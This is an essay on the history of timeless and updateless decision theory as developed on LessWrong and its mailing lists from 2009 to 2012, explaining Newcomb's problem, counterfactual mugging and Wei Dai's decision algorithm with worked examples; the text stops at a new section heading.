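# How timeless, updateless and proof-based decision theories were developed, 2009 to 2012

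## The problems and theories that the participants started from

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will bring about. Between 2009 and 2012, a small group of people, most of them unpaid, developed several new decision theories on LessWrong, a public web forum, and on a private mailing list. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, produced timeless decision theory. Wei Dai, a programmer and cryptographer, produced updateless decision theory. Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov then wrote versions in which an agent picks its action by searching for mathematical proofs about itself. Yudkowsky worked for a small non-profit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence ("the institute"), which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

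The group started from an old dispute in academic philosophy between supporters of causal decision theory (CDT) and supporters of evidential decision theory (EDT). They thought that each theory leads to the wrong choice in some well-known thought experiments. They also wanted a replacement precise enough to specify a computer program, which philosophers had seldom asked for.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

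Followers of CDT and of EDT agree that an agent should pick the act with the highest expected utility, that is, the average value of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A and S)

Here A is the act, the sum runs over the possible states S of the world, and U measures how much the agent values an outcome. The disagreement is about the word "if". An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows why the formula needs the word. A student reasons that he will either pass his exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that he should therefore not study. He has forgotten that he is more likely to pass if he studies.

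In EDT, "P(S if A)" is the ordinary conditional probability P(S | A), which is how probable S is given the news that the agent does A. The agent therefore picks the act that would be the best news. In CDT, "P(S if A)" is how probable S would be if the agent brought A about, counting only what A causes. The two readings agree for the student, because studying is both a cause of passing and a sign of it. They differ when an act is a sign of something that it does not cause. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but the first toss has no influence on the second.

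### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard test case in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who had devised it. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a very reliable predictor forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and otherwise left the box empty. The agent knows all this.

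Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time. An agent that follows EDT works out what it should expect on learning of each choice:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

So it takes one box. With these sums of money, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate.

An agent that follows CDT reasons that the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and that nothing it does now can change that. If q is the probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so the agent takes both boxes and very probably gets $1,000.

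Most decision theorists side with CDT here, though they know that one-boxers end up richer. They usually answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who criticised the institute's later work in *On Functional Decision Theory*, holds that two-boxing is rational even though almost everyone who irrationally takes one box leaves with a million dollars. A causal theorist can agree that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before meeting the predictor. They would still call the act itself irrational, because they judge an act given the agent's circumstances at the time, and the content of the box is already fixed by then.

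In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that two-boxers' losses in Newcomb's problem count against their rationality. He granted that losses would not count against people's rationality if a being rewarded something other than their choices, such as having a certain gene or reasoning by the rule "list the options in alphabetical order and take the last". But Newcomb's predictor, he argued, pays anyone who takes one box, however they reasoned. A two-boxer who wishes he had been a one-boxer envies only another person's choice, and nothing stops him from making that choice himself.

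Causal theorists also have a reply to this, which Yudkowsky quotes from James Joyce's *Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*. A two-boxer there explains that when she wishes she were the one-boxing type, she is wishing for the one-boxer's options, not endorsing the one-boxer's choice. The dispute is over whether to compare acts with the world held fixed or to compare how well agents who choose differently do. Yudkowsky conceded that his argument was not a decisive criticism of CDT. Researchers who followed mostly took one-boxing as a requirement and looked for the sort of theory that would meet it.

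### Three further problems

EDT handles Newcomb's problem well, but the smoking lesion is the standard argument against it. The philosopher Brian Skyrms described the idea in a 1980 book, in a passage that Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* reproduces. He imagined that a lesion in the artery wall causes both hardening of the arteries and a taste for cholesterol, while cholesterol itself does no harm, and he thought that a man who believed this would be a fool to refuse eggs Benedict. He added a second version, based on a suggestion by the statistician R. A. Fisher, in which a gene causes both smoking and lung cancer. Suppose that smoking is worth $1,000 to you, that cancer is as bad as losing $1,000,000, that everyone with the gene gets cancer and nobody else does, and that 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers carry it. Your expected loss is $799,000 conditional on smoking and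 $200,000 conditional on abstaining, so according to EDT you should abstain. But smoking leaves you $1,000 better off whether or not you carry the gene, so according to CDT you should smoke, and nearly everyone agrees. Yudkowsky's paper *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) replaces smoking with chewing gum and cancer with throat abscesses, so that readers' existing beliefs about smoking don't affect their judgment.

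The philosopher Ellery Eells defended EDT against this objection by arguing that an agent with enough self-knowledge would already have noticed its own craving, so smoking would tell it nothing more about its genes. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), an institute report from after the period, presents a case designed to avoid Eells's reply. An investing program assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the program's behaviour finds out whether the scandal is real. He then sends a demand for $100 million, but only if there is no scandal and the program would pay, or there is a scandal and the program would refuse. On receiving the demand, a program that follows EDT calculates that it will lose $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses, so it pays. But paying does not change whether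 there is a scandal. A program that would pay loses about $100.2 million on average, while one that would refuse loses $0.6 million.

In the prisoner's dilemma, CDT recommends defecting even against an exact copy of oneself. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The players are identical deterministic programs that know they are identical, and they play only once. A CDT agent assigns some fixed probability p to its opponent's cooperating, so its expected payoff is 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting. It therefore defects, its copy does the same, and each gets 1 when both could have had 2. The problem also arises with an inexact copy. If the opponent matches the agent's move 90% of the time, the expected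 payoff is 1.8 conditional on cooperating and 1.2 conditional on defecting. EDT recommends cooperation here, but many causal theorists hold that defecting against one's own copy is still the rational choice.

Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is used as an objection to both CDT and EDT. A man is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take him to town if he will pay her, say, $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce the promise, but she is very good at judging whether people will keep their word, and she leaves behind anyone who will not. Once in town, a man who follows CDT would refuse to pay, because the ride is in the past and paying would only lose him money. A man who follows EDT would also refuse, for a reason that mattered in later work. He already knows that he is safe, so his survival has probability 1 whether he pays or not, and paying is no longer good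 news about anything. The correlation that led EDT to the right answer in Newcomb's problem has vanished, because he has taken account of what he has seen. The driver foresees that each man would refuse, so she leaves him in the desert, where he dies.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, a much later statement of the programme, make the same charges, that CDT fails on Newcomb's problem, EDT on the smoking lesion, and both on the hitchhiker. A satisfactory theory would need a single rule that leads an agent to take one box, smoke, cooperate with its copy and pay the driver. This is difficult because, with the figures above, Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion each include an act that gains $1,000 in every case but is also evidence that the million is missing. To treat the two problems differently, a theory must take into account where that correlation comes from.

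### Causal graphs and surgery

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, had developed a mathematical language for such questions. It uses causal graphs, in which each variable is a node and an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. In his paper, Yudkowsky introduces the method with the example of a wet sidewalk. The season influences whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs, and either rain or the sprinkler can make the sidewalk wet.

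Suppose half the year is dry and half is rainy. In the dry half, the sprinkler runs on 80% of days and it rains on 10%. In the rainy half, the sprinkler runs on 10% of days and it rains on 60%. Over the whole year, the chance of rain on a given day is 35%. If you see the sprinkler running, you can infer that this is probably the dry season (the odds are 8 to 1), and the chance of rain falls to about 16%. If you instead switch the sprinkler on yourself, you learn nothing about the season, and the chance of rain stays at 35%. Pearl represents your intervention by performing "surgery" on the graph, which means deleting every arrow that leads into the sprinkler node, setting the node to "on", and recomputing everything downstream.

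Surgery on a causal graph gives causal decision theory an exact form. The agent cuts the node for its action off from its causes, sets it to each available act in turn, and compares the expected utilities. In the smoking lesion problem, the surgery removes the arrow from the gene to smoking, so abstaining no longer seems to make the gene less likely. In Newcomb's problem, it removes the arrow from the agent's disposition to its choice. The predictor relied on that disposition, so the content of the box stays the same whichever act the agent sets.

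The weakness of the procedure is clearest when the players are two copies of a program. The graph has one node for each player's move and no arrow between them. Surgery on the first node leaves the second unchanged, so the calculation includes an outcome in which one copy cooperates and the other defects. That outcome is impossible, since the copies are the same program with the same input. The link between their moves is logical, and Pearl's graphs, as usually drawn, contain no node for it. Yudkowsky later tried to add one in his timeless decision theory.

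### Uncertainty about logical facts

Putting a logical fact into a graph requires being able to be uncertain about it, which standard probability theory does not allow because its axioms give probability 1 to every logical truth. Yet someone who knows the rules of arithmetic but has not yet multiplied two ten-digit numbers is unsure of the product, and someone who has the full text of a program but has not yet run it is unsure of the output, even though both answers follow from what they know. This is called logical uncertainty. Dai was thinking about it years before LessWrong existed. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists a mailing-list post of his from August 2005 with the subject "uncertainty in mathematics".

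A program that reasons about its own decision has to consider what would happen if it took each available action, but its action is the output of a known computation, so in principle only one of those actions is logically possible. Soares and Fallenstein point out that this causes a problem for EDT. If the agent has an accurate enough description of a deterministic world, every act that it will not take has probability zero, and a probability conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined. One can make the agent artificially unsure of what it will do, but then it may pick up irrelevant correlations. For example, an agent might be almost certain to choose badly, and choose well only if a cosmic ray struck its circuits. Conditional on the good act, the agent infers that radiation has damaged it, and it may rate the act lower for that reason. Much of the work of 2010 to 2012 tried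 to give meaning to "if this program returned something else".

### Why builders of self-modifying AI cared

The institute worked on Newcomb's problem because it expected that an advanced AI would be able to read and rewrite its own code, and hoped to find a design that would still behave well after rewriting itself.

A program that follows CDT might learn that it will face the predictor next week. If it changes nothing, the predictor will examine it, foresee two-boxing and leave the opaque box empty. If it rewrites itself today into a program that one-boxes, the predictor will foresee that and put in the million. CDT recommends the rewrite because it would causally affect the prediction. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would not choose to replace its own decision procedure, so the CDT program is not reflectively consistent. If an engineer had verified the original program, that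 verification would not cover the new one.

The replacement would not necessarily be a good general theory either. A CDT agent values a rewrite only for its effects, so its new program would one-box when the prediction is made after the rewrite but, as far as this reasoning goes, would have no reason to one-box when the prediction was made earlier. Soares and Fallenstein note a similar oddity with copies. A CDT agent that can alter one of two copied programs after the copying but before the game will alter it to defect. Yudkowsky wanted to find the general theory directly. In 2008 he wrote that an agent that expects Newcomb-like situations without knowing their details would have to give itself a disposition that earns high rewards across all of them, and he asked whether anyone could specify such a disposition formally.

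How much this counts against CDT depends on what the theory is used for. It does not refute CDT for philosophers who use it to judge single acts, since they already accept that preparing to one-box is wise. But it is a serious defect if CDT is the specification for a machine that can change its own decision procedure. The participants were mostly interested in such machines, which explains much of why they and academic decision theorists failed to understand each other.

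### What existed by early 2009

Several people had independently found parts of an answer. In 1985 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued, under the name "superrationality", that players who reason alike should cooperate. In 2002 Hal Finney raised ideas on a mailing list that Dai later judged "pretty close to some of the ideas behind TDT", as Timelines Wiki records. By 2007 Joshua Von Korff had told the philosopher Kenny Easwaran about a procedure that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem.

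Dai's own contribution appeared on the everything-list, a mailing list that he had started in 1998 for discussing the idea that all possible universes exist. On 29 March 2006 Dai (2006), in *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure*, asked the list to think of a decision maker as a piece of a mathematical structure. Ideally, he proposed, it would choose as follows:

1. Identify the mathematical structure that is "me" at this moment.
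2. Identify the larger structures that contain it.
3. Decide which of those to care about.
4. For each available option, deduce its consequences in every one of those structures.
5. Take the option whose whole set of consequences one prefers.

Dai wanted to argue that any difference between physical and mathematical existence would play no part in an ideal decision. In his procedure, the agent considers the consequences of its choice in all of the structures together, without asking which one it is really in. How much it cares about each structure takes the place of probability. Dai developed this feature three years later, and he came to call the message a "proto-UDT", after the initials of his updateless decision theory.

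Brent Meeker, another member of the list, objected that this makes the agent both a part of the structure and something outside it that does the caring. Dai answered that a mathematical structure can itself care and decide. It only seems to stand outside, he said, because it cannot deduce its own decision in advance. If there were a method for predicting one's own decisions, someone could build an AI that applies the method to itself and then does the opposite. This argument proves a little less than Dai claimed. It shows that no method works for every agent, but not that an agent without such a contrary rule could never predict its own decision. From 2010 on, the participants deliberately built this kind of rule into their programs.

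In *Good and Real*, published in May 2006, the computer scientist Gary Drescher argued that genuine choice is possible in a deterministic universe. He also argued that it can be rational to act for the sake of an outcome that the act does not cause, as one-boxers do. Yudkowsky's paper cites the book, and Drescher later joined the discussions.

Yudkowsky also had a theory, but almost nobody could read it. In his Newcomb post of January 2008, he said that he had worked out a formal account of one-boxing, but that writing it up had begun to turn into a small book and he had shelved it because other books mattered more. He added that it would make a nice PhD thesis, if someone would accept it as his. He outlined the theory a year and a half later in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), which opens with Dai's complaint that Yudkowsky could have saved people a lot of time by saying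 earlier that it "mainly had to do with logical uncertainty".

The post had appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog where Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were the main writers. According to Deku-shrub's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky had made less progress on AI safety than he wanted, and had turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought future researchers would need. In February 2009 his posts became the initial content of LessWrong, where anyone could post and readers voted on what they read. Dai's first post there, on 7 April, compared Newcomb's problem with the one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

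## Counterfactual mugging and Wei Dai's first updateless theory, March to August 2009

In March 2009, the month after LessWrong opened, Nesov posted a problem there called *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). It resembles Parfit's hitchhiker but is harder to accept. Omega, LessWrong's name for an honest and very reliable predictor, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. Had it landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails.

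Before the toss, someone who would pay can expect to gain:

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

Someone who would refuse can expect $0, because no money changes hands whichever way the coin lands. But you have already seen the coin, and an agent that updates on this gives heads a probability of 0. It therefore values paying at −$100 and refusing at $0, so it refuses. Before the toss, it is better to be a payer even if Omega is imperfect, as long as its probability a of predicting correctly is above 50.5%, because payers average −$50 + $5,000a and refusers average $5,000(1 − a).

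Nesov ruled out the easy reasons to pay. You learn of the game only after the toss, so you cannot have bound yourself beforehand, say by a contract that costs you $1,000 if you refuse. You will never meet Omega again. You also cannot count on another version of you collecting the $10,000 in a different branch of a quantum universe, because Nesov stipulated a coin that lands the same way in nearly all branches. Unlike the hitchhiker, who gets his life in return for paying, the person who pays Omega gets nothing.

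CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay, as LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* notes. Yudkowsky had argued that losing money by two-boxing counts against an agent's rationality, and Nesov asked whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit is an example of "winning". Whether payers win depends on who is compared. Among everyone who might face Omega's coin, payers end up richer on average, but among those who have seen tails, every refuser is $100 ahead of every payer.

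### Objections and replies

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a LessWrong post of July 2009, called the reaction the biggest hornet's nest its author had seen on the site. One commenter complained that Omega rewards a precommitment, which you can make only before the coin toss, but asks for a commitment afterwards. By then you know something your earlier self did not, and if rational people update on new information, it is unclear why you should act as your earlier self would have wished.

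The usual reply was that you should want to be the sort of person who pays, since such people have an even chance of $10,000, and that being that sort of person means paying when the time comes. A user called MBlume said a rational agent should treat "what would you do in situation X?" and "what would you like to precommit to doing in X?" as the same question. A commenter who worked on self-modifying AI added that any agent that refuses in such situations will rewrite itself into one that pays, and that he spent little time on decision theories with this instability. As in Newcomb's problem, though, this gives a reason only to an agent that expects the offer, not to one that has already seen tails.

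It was also unclear how much the earlier self should know. One proposed rule was to do whatever your past self would have committed to "given perfect knowledge". But a past self with perfect knowledge would have known that the coin would land tails and would have committed to refusing. Another reader asked which state of knowledge he should judge from, if not his actual one. The same issue came up in the July post, in a discussion of where the 0.5 in Nesov's sum comes from. Someone who hears about the problem in advance can assign equal chances to encountering the heads case and the tails case. That doesn't help the person in Nesov's problem, who first hears of the game after losing the coin toss.

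A different objection introduced No-mega, an equally honest being that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose a box contains No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A payer averages $4,950 × (1 − p) and a refuser $10,000 × p, so refusing is the better policy once p is above about 33%. Nesov answered that he recommended paying only in the situation he had described. Others replied that No-mega is only one of many imaginable beings, some of which would reward payers. The *Counterfactual Mugging* thread also includes a version in which Omega scans your brain and empties your bank account if you have committed to paying. The right policy does depend on which beings the agent thought likely beforehand, but that is true of any policy.

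Some readers wanted to pay without giving up causal reasoning. Suppose Omega predicts you by running a perfect simulation of you. You can't tell whether you are the simulation, and if you are, your paying causes the real you to receive $10,000. This would give a causal theorist a reason to pay, but only if Omega predicts by simulation. One reader pointed out in reply that Omega might work out your answer without simulating you, perhaps by checking which decision theory you follow.

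People's intuitions also shifted with the details. In one reader's version, a lottery company has two $100 tickets left, one of which wins $10,000, and it calls while you are out. Your friend Bob buys one for you, it loses, and he asks you for the $100. Those who answered thought you owed him the money, though others noted that you have a friendship to keep up, and that Bob's giving you any winnings did not depend on your willingness to repay him. In another reader's version, Omega asks you to murder fifteen people, and would have given you the secret of friendly AI if the coin had landed heads. One objection was that anyone who seems to face this choice is more likely to have gone insane. A commenter who imagined a world where everyone was used to Omega's offers felt much less uncomfortable, and concluded that part of what he had taken for an ethical constraint was a social one.

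I find one further comment in the thread the most useful, because it identifies what the dispute turns on.

An agent whose prior and utility function cover only the world in which the coin landed tails has no reason to pay. Other agents pay because they still care about what happens on heads, even though they know the coin landed tails. Nobody in the thread showed that a rational agent must care about this. In the theory Dai published that August, the agent's designer builds this concern into the agent from the start.

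Von Korff had already described a case in which a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day. A commenter quoted Easwaran's 2007 account of it and recognised the case as the same problem as counterfactual mugging. Von Korff's procedure was to plan all your future decisions now so that they maximise your expected utility as you now see it, and then to stick to the plan.

### Dai's decision algorithm

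Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) on 13 August. He began by saying that Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish his timeless decision theory soon, so Dai would try to combine ideas from the forum with a few of his own.

He asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has its own source code, S, and a string of bits, X, which contains all its memories and sensory data. It must return another string, Y, as its decision. The question is what S should be, so "Run S" does not explain how to choose Y.

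Dai then asks what follows if S, given X, returns Y instead of some other string Z. Any program that calls S as a subroutine with input X will receive Y, and someone who knows that program can trace how this changes the rest of its run. Dai calls these changes the computational consequences of the choice.

He calls a wider class of effects "logical consequences". A program may call a different subroutine, S′, that always gives the same output as S for the same input. The choice of Y then affects that program too, although it contains no copy of S. The relation can also be looser. S′ might return only the first bit of S's output, or agree with S on only some inputs. So when two copies play the prisoner's dilemma, each copy's move is a consequence of the other's choice.

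Dai treats the physical universe as a program P that calls S, or more generally as a mathematical object that contains S. When the AI receives input X, it finds every place where P calls S with X and picks the output that makes P run the way the AI most prefers.

The AI may not know which program its universe is, so its designer gives it a list of programs, ⟨P1, P2, P3, …⟩, and a utility function over lists of execution histories, ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, where each Ei is a complete record of how Pi runs. If the AI's preferences about one program do not depend on what happens in another, the utility function reduces to a probability for each program and a utility for each history.

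Even with the programs in front of it, the AI cannot deduce everything that they would do. Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition subroutine" which, for each possible output Y, somehow supplies a probability distribution P_Y over the lists of histories. The AI returns the Y with the highest value of:

Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩)

A reader asked how the choice of Y could affect this sum, since both functions take only histories as arguments. The choice matters because each Y has its own distribution, indicated by the subscript. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, the AI sees that the world program calls S twice, once in the predictor's simulation and once for the actual choice. If S returns "one box", both calls return it, and the AI gets the million.

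The AI uses the observation X only to identify which calls it is answering, never to change the weights on the programs. This is the "updateless" part of what people later named updateless decision theory. In this post's version, UDT1, the AI picks an output for the input it received, while in its successor, UDT1.1, the AI picks a whole policy.

The mathematical intuition is the main difficulty. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, restated the theory formally and observed that Dai does not explain how the intuition works, so the formalism doesn't settle how much access it has to the programs' source code. In the comments, Slepnev, who posted as cousin_it, tried to avoid the problem. In his version, the world program calls an opaque oracle that is guaranteed to return the agent's future output. The agent simulates the world once for each available choice, substituting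 that choice for the oracle's answer, and picks the one with the best outcome. The agent then one-boxes without an endless regress of simulations. Dai doubted that this was general enough. An AI that met Omega in real life would have to recognise for itself that part of the world was predicting it, and a person who marks those parts in advance may already have solved most of the problem.

### The mugging as a program

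Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging, with heads and tails swapped: in his version Omega asks for the money on heads and pays the reward on tails. The AI starts with $100. If the coin lands heads, the program calls S with the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if the answer is "give $100". If the coin lands tails, the program asks a prediction function what S would return on "heads", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". With a perfect predictor, the final balances are:

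| Coin | S pays on "heads" | S refuses on "heads" |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | $0 | $100 |
| Tails | $10,100 | $100 |
| Average | $5,050 | $100 |

The difference between the averages is Nesov's $4,950. An agent that updates would see "heads", drop the tails row, compare $0 for paying with $100 for refusing, and refuse. Dai's AI pays because it keeps both rows, since the result of the prediction function on tails depends on what S returns on "heads".

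The predictor need not be perfect, but for the AI to pay, its mathematical intuition must judge that paying raises the probability of a prediction of payment by more than one percentage point. With these sums, paying costs $50 on average and each percentage point is worth $50. Dai had not yet said how to make that judgment.

### How Bayesian behaviour returns

Dai's second example shows why an AI that never updates can still learn. An urn contains five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the AI sees the colours drawn so far and states a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. Its goal is to maximise its average score over all the possible orders of the balls.

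Suppose the first two balls are red. There are 252 possible colour sequences, all equally likely, and 56 of them begin with two reds. In the other 196, nothing calls S with the history "red, red", and nothing else depends on what S would answer. These sequences add the same amount to the average whatever the AI says, so it can ignore them without setting their probability to zero. In the 56 that matter, the third ball is red in 21 and white in 35. The AI should therefore choose the p that maximises 21 × log₂ p + 35 × log₂(1 − p), which is p = 21/56 = 0.375. A Bayesian gets the same number because three of the eight remaining balls are red.

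In Dai's sample run, the balls come out red, red, white, white, red, red, red, and then three whites. The AI's predictions are 0.5, 0.444, 0.375, 0.429, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, then 0 for the last three draws, when no red balls remain. The total score is −7.98, the logarithm of 1/252.

Updating makes no difference to the AI's behaviour here because its response to the observation does not affect what happens in the worlds that the observation rules out. In counterfactual mugging, the response does affect the ruled-out world, because Omega's prediction in one world depends on the AI's answer in the other. Ordinary Bayesian updating is therefore a shortcut that works when the AI's response has no effect on the ruled-out worlds.

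### Dai's motives and what he left open

Dai's third and most ambitious example drew on the physicist Max Tegmark's proposal that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. An AI in such a world would need preferences over all mathematical structures, and Dai imagined it "optimizing" whatever parts of mathematics depend on its decisions and are within reach of its reasoning. He suggested treating this as the default setting, since we can't rule out that Tegmark is right, or that we care about mathematical structures directly. A reader asked why he insisted on taking on a harder problem before the theory worked in simple, finite worlds. Dai answered that he wanted to show how much work remained, and that the subject had long interested him.

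This interest had led Dai to the theory. He asked Yudkowsky what the consequences of a decision could be, other than logical ones, if all mathematical structures exist. Dai found that his 2001 post to the everything-list already contained the essential idea, five years before the message he later called a proto-UDT. He recalled thinking that this way of making decisions was so alien that probably nobody could practise it. He did not take the idea much further then, partly because he was less interested in AI and partly because he thought an AI ought to come up with such ideas by itself.

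*List of Problems That Motivated UDT*, which Dai posted in June 2012, collects the problems that had helped motivate UDT1 and leaves out any that came up after the 2009 post. Dai had noticed that he kept writing comments saying UDT could be seen as a step towards solving some problem. One entry was quantum immortality, the idea that in a branching universe you should always expect to find yourself in a branch where you survive. A reader objected that this didn't belong on the list, because once you have decided how much you value each branch, CDT and EDT recommend the same act as UDT. The objection seems fair if a decision theory only has to choose acts, but Dai had wanted more than that since 2006, when he replaced the question of which world you are in with that of which worlds you care about.

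Dai named two major open problems in the 2009 post. The first was logical uncertainty, for which the mathematical intuition was only a placeholder. He wasn't sure that maximising expected utility was the right response to uncertainty about mathematics, and called that a placeholder too. The second was how to translate human preferences, which are vague and concern things like people and places, into exact preferences about the execution of programs. When Yudkowsky credited him with a reflectively consistent algorithm, Dai replied that he hadn't found one yet, because the proposal had "huge gaps that need to be filled".

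### Who thought of not updating

Yudkowsky had been unable to handle counterfactual mugging with his own theory. He explained in the comments that once you have seen the coin, your probability for heads is no longer 0.5, and an answer computed from the new probability is not the reflectively consistent one. He congratulated Dai on possibly solving one of his open problems, and thought there might be an argument that any agent expecting to meet such muggings must adopt the updateless approach.

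Yudkowsky also found the approach startling. Suppose a fair coin is flipped. On tails you will wake in a red room, while on heads one copy of you will wake in a red room and a googolplex of copies in green rooms. You wake and see red. If you treat yourself as a random pick from the copies, you should be practically certain of tails, since on heads you would almost surely have seen green. Dai's agent acts as though the chance of tails were still 50%, because its response to a red room controls one body in each of two equally weighted worlds. Yudkowsky called this "a huge bullet to bite even by my standards", and could not yet see how to interpret the behaviour in terms of beliefs.

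Dai credited Nesov with the no-update solution and said he had only understood it and restated it more clearly. Nesov replied that he had been talking about the approach for months and had devised counterfactual mugging to show where it applies. He saw it as ordinary expected-utility maximisation applied to a whole strategy, or to the agent's source code, instead of to single decisions. Dai told him that readers almost needed to have had the same idea already to understand his scattered comments, and urged him to write longer posts. Another participant said that he and a colleague had noticed the rule about four months before Nesov posted it. They had not polished it for publication, partly because it didn't explain how to reason about programs that refer to each other's outputs.

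Yudkowsky at first attributed counterfactual mugging to Drescher, who then joined the thread to explain that his book *Good and Real* contains a similar problem. It is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the large box turns out to be empty, and Drescher argues that it is still rational to forgo the $1,000. He thought Nesov's version was simpler and more dramatic, and that the analysis on LessWrong was more formal than his own.

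### Would two designers' AIs cooperate?

The longest dispute under Dai's post began with a puzzle he posed. Omega asks two people, each at least as skilled as Yudkowsky and Nesov, to design one AI each. Each AI first faces problems such as Newcomb's and counterfactual mugging on its own. The two AIs then play one round of the prisoner's dilemma against each other, with their source code hidden. Each designer's payoff is his AI's total score.

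Dai thought it was not irrational for people to defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and that the two designers' decisions were logically independent. Each would then want his AI to defect, even if that meant adding an exception to an otherwise timeless or updateless algorithm, which a good decision theory shouldn't need.

He tried to remove the need for one with a rule he called exceptionless decision theory. Under this rule, the AI works out the giant table of responses its creator would have written, given unlimited time and computing power, and returns the entry for its current input. Dai conjectured that if the creator followed CDT, the AI would take one box in Newcomb's problem and defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Yudkowsky objected that "do what my programmer would want me to do" was not defined formally enough, because all the complexity was hidden in "would want".

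Yudkowsky's main reply was that Dai had contradicted himself. Dai had applied the same reasoning to every designer to conclude that they would all defect, and then had called their decisions independent. Yudkowsky said the decisions were physically independent but logically extremely dependent. His theory also required no exception, because an agent that follows it cooperates only if its choosing to do so makes the other player's cooperation sufficiently more likely, given the payoffs.

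Dai then imagined a designer with a brain lesion that makes him unknowingly program his AI to defect. If everyone else's AI cooperates, his AI takes advantage of them. One participant answered that the designer was just lucky, and that nobody can copy his success on purpose, since deliberately giving yourself a lesion is a way of deciding to defect. Yudkowsky added that the lesion would have to be rare and unpredictable, because if enough designers built defectors, the other AIs would expect defection and defect too.

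Dai then made a more careful argument. Some designers might adopt Yudkowsky's theory on hearing of it, but probably not nearly all of them, and their AIs could not tell which other AIs also followed it. The payoffs from the first section illustrate the consequences. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose that a fraction f of the AIs follow Yudkowsky's theory and make the same choice, while the others always defect. The first group averages 2f if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it should cooperate when f is above one half. But the AIs that always defect then average 3f + (1 − f), or 1 + 2f, which is 1 more than the cooperators get. Yudkowsky accepted most of Dai's argument, including the conclusion that AIs that do not follow his theory would do better.

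They still disagreed about how many agents would end up in the first group. Dai argued that an agent that always defects has no reason to convert unless it can prove its conversion to others, because the other player's move would otherwise be the same either way and cooperating would only lower its score. Yudkowsky replied that holding the other player's move constant is like holding the contents of the boxes constant in Newcomb's problem, and so assumes the answer. Dai objected that in his scenario agents could not know or guess each other's source code, and that evidence about it could be faked. Yudkowsky said that Dai was guessing at their code every time he argued that they would defect. He added that if the first three dealings between alien civilisations ended in mutual cooperation, Dai would expect the fourth to end the same way, and that only a logical correlation could explain that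 expectation.

I don't think this reply fully meets Dai's case.

A correlation between most reasoners does not help them against the few who reason differently, and Dai had assumed that there would be some. He illustrated this by imagining himself as a secret dissenter who pretends to be convinced, builds an AI that defects, and has it alter his memory so that no evidence remains. He asked why he should change his mind instead of winning.

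Nesov did not fully side with either of them. He held that merely knowing another player exists creates some logical dependence between the players. But he denied that this means they should cooperate, even when both know they follow the same theory. If players can randomise, one might always cooperate while the other defects 10% of the time. With the payoffs above, they would average 1.8 and 2.1, and both would do better than under mutual defection. Choosing among such outcomes is a bargaining problem, which Nesov did not know how to solve.

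Dai and Yudkowsky came closer to agreeing on the practical question. Dai suggested programming an AI to estimate the proportions of each kind of agent and decide for itself what to become, and Yudkowsky also thought the calculation was best left to AIs. But Dai doubted that anyone could make sense of such problems without a formal theory of logical correlation. Slepnev remarked that the problem still wouldn't stay solved after a hundred comments, which was why people had to formalise things. Dai conceded that Slepnev might be right, but said he was lazy and would try once more to resolve it in words.

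## Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and the debate of August 2009

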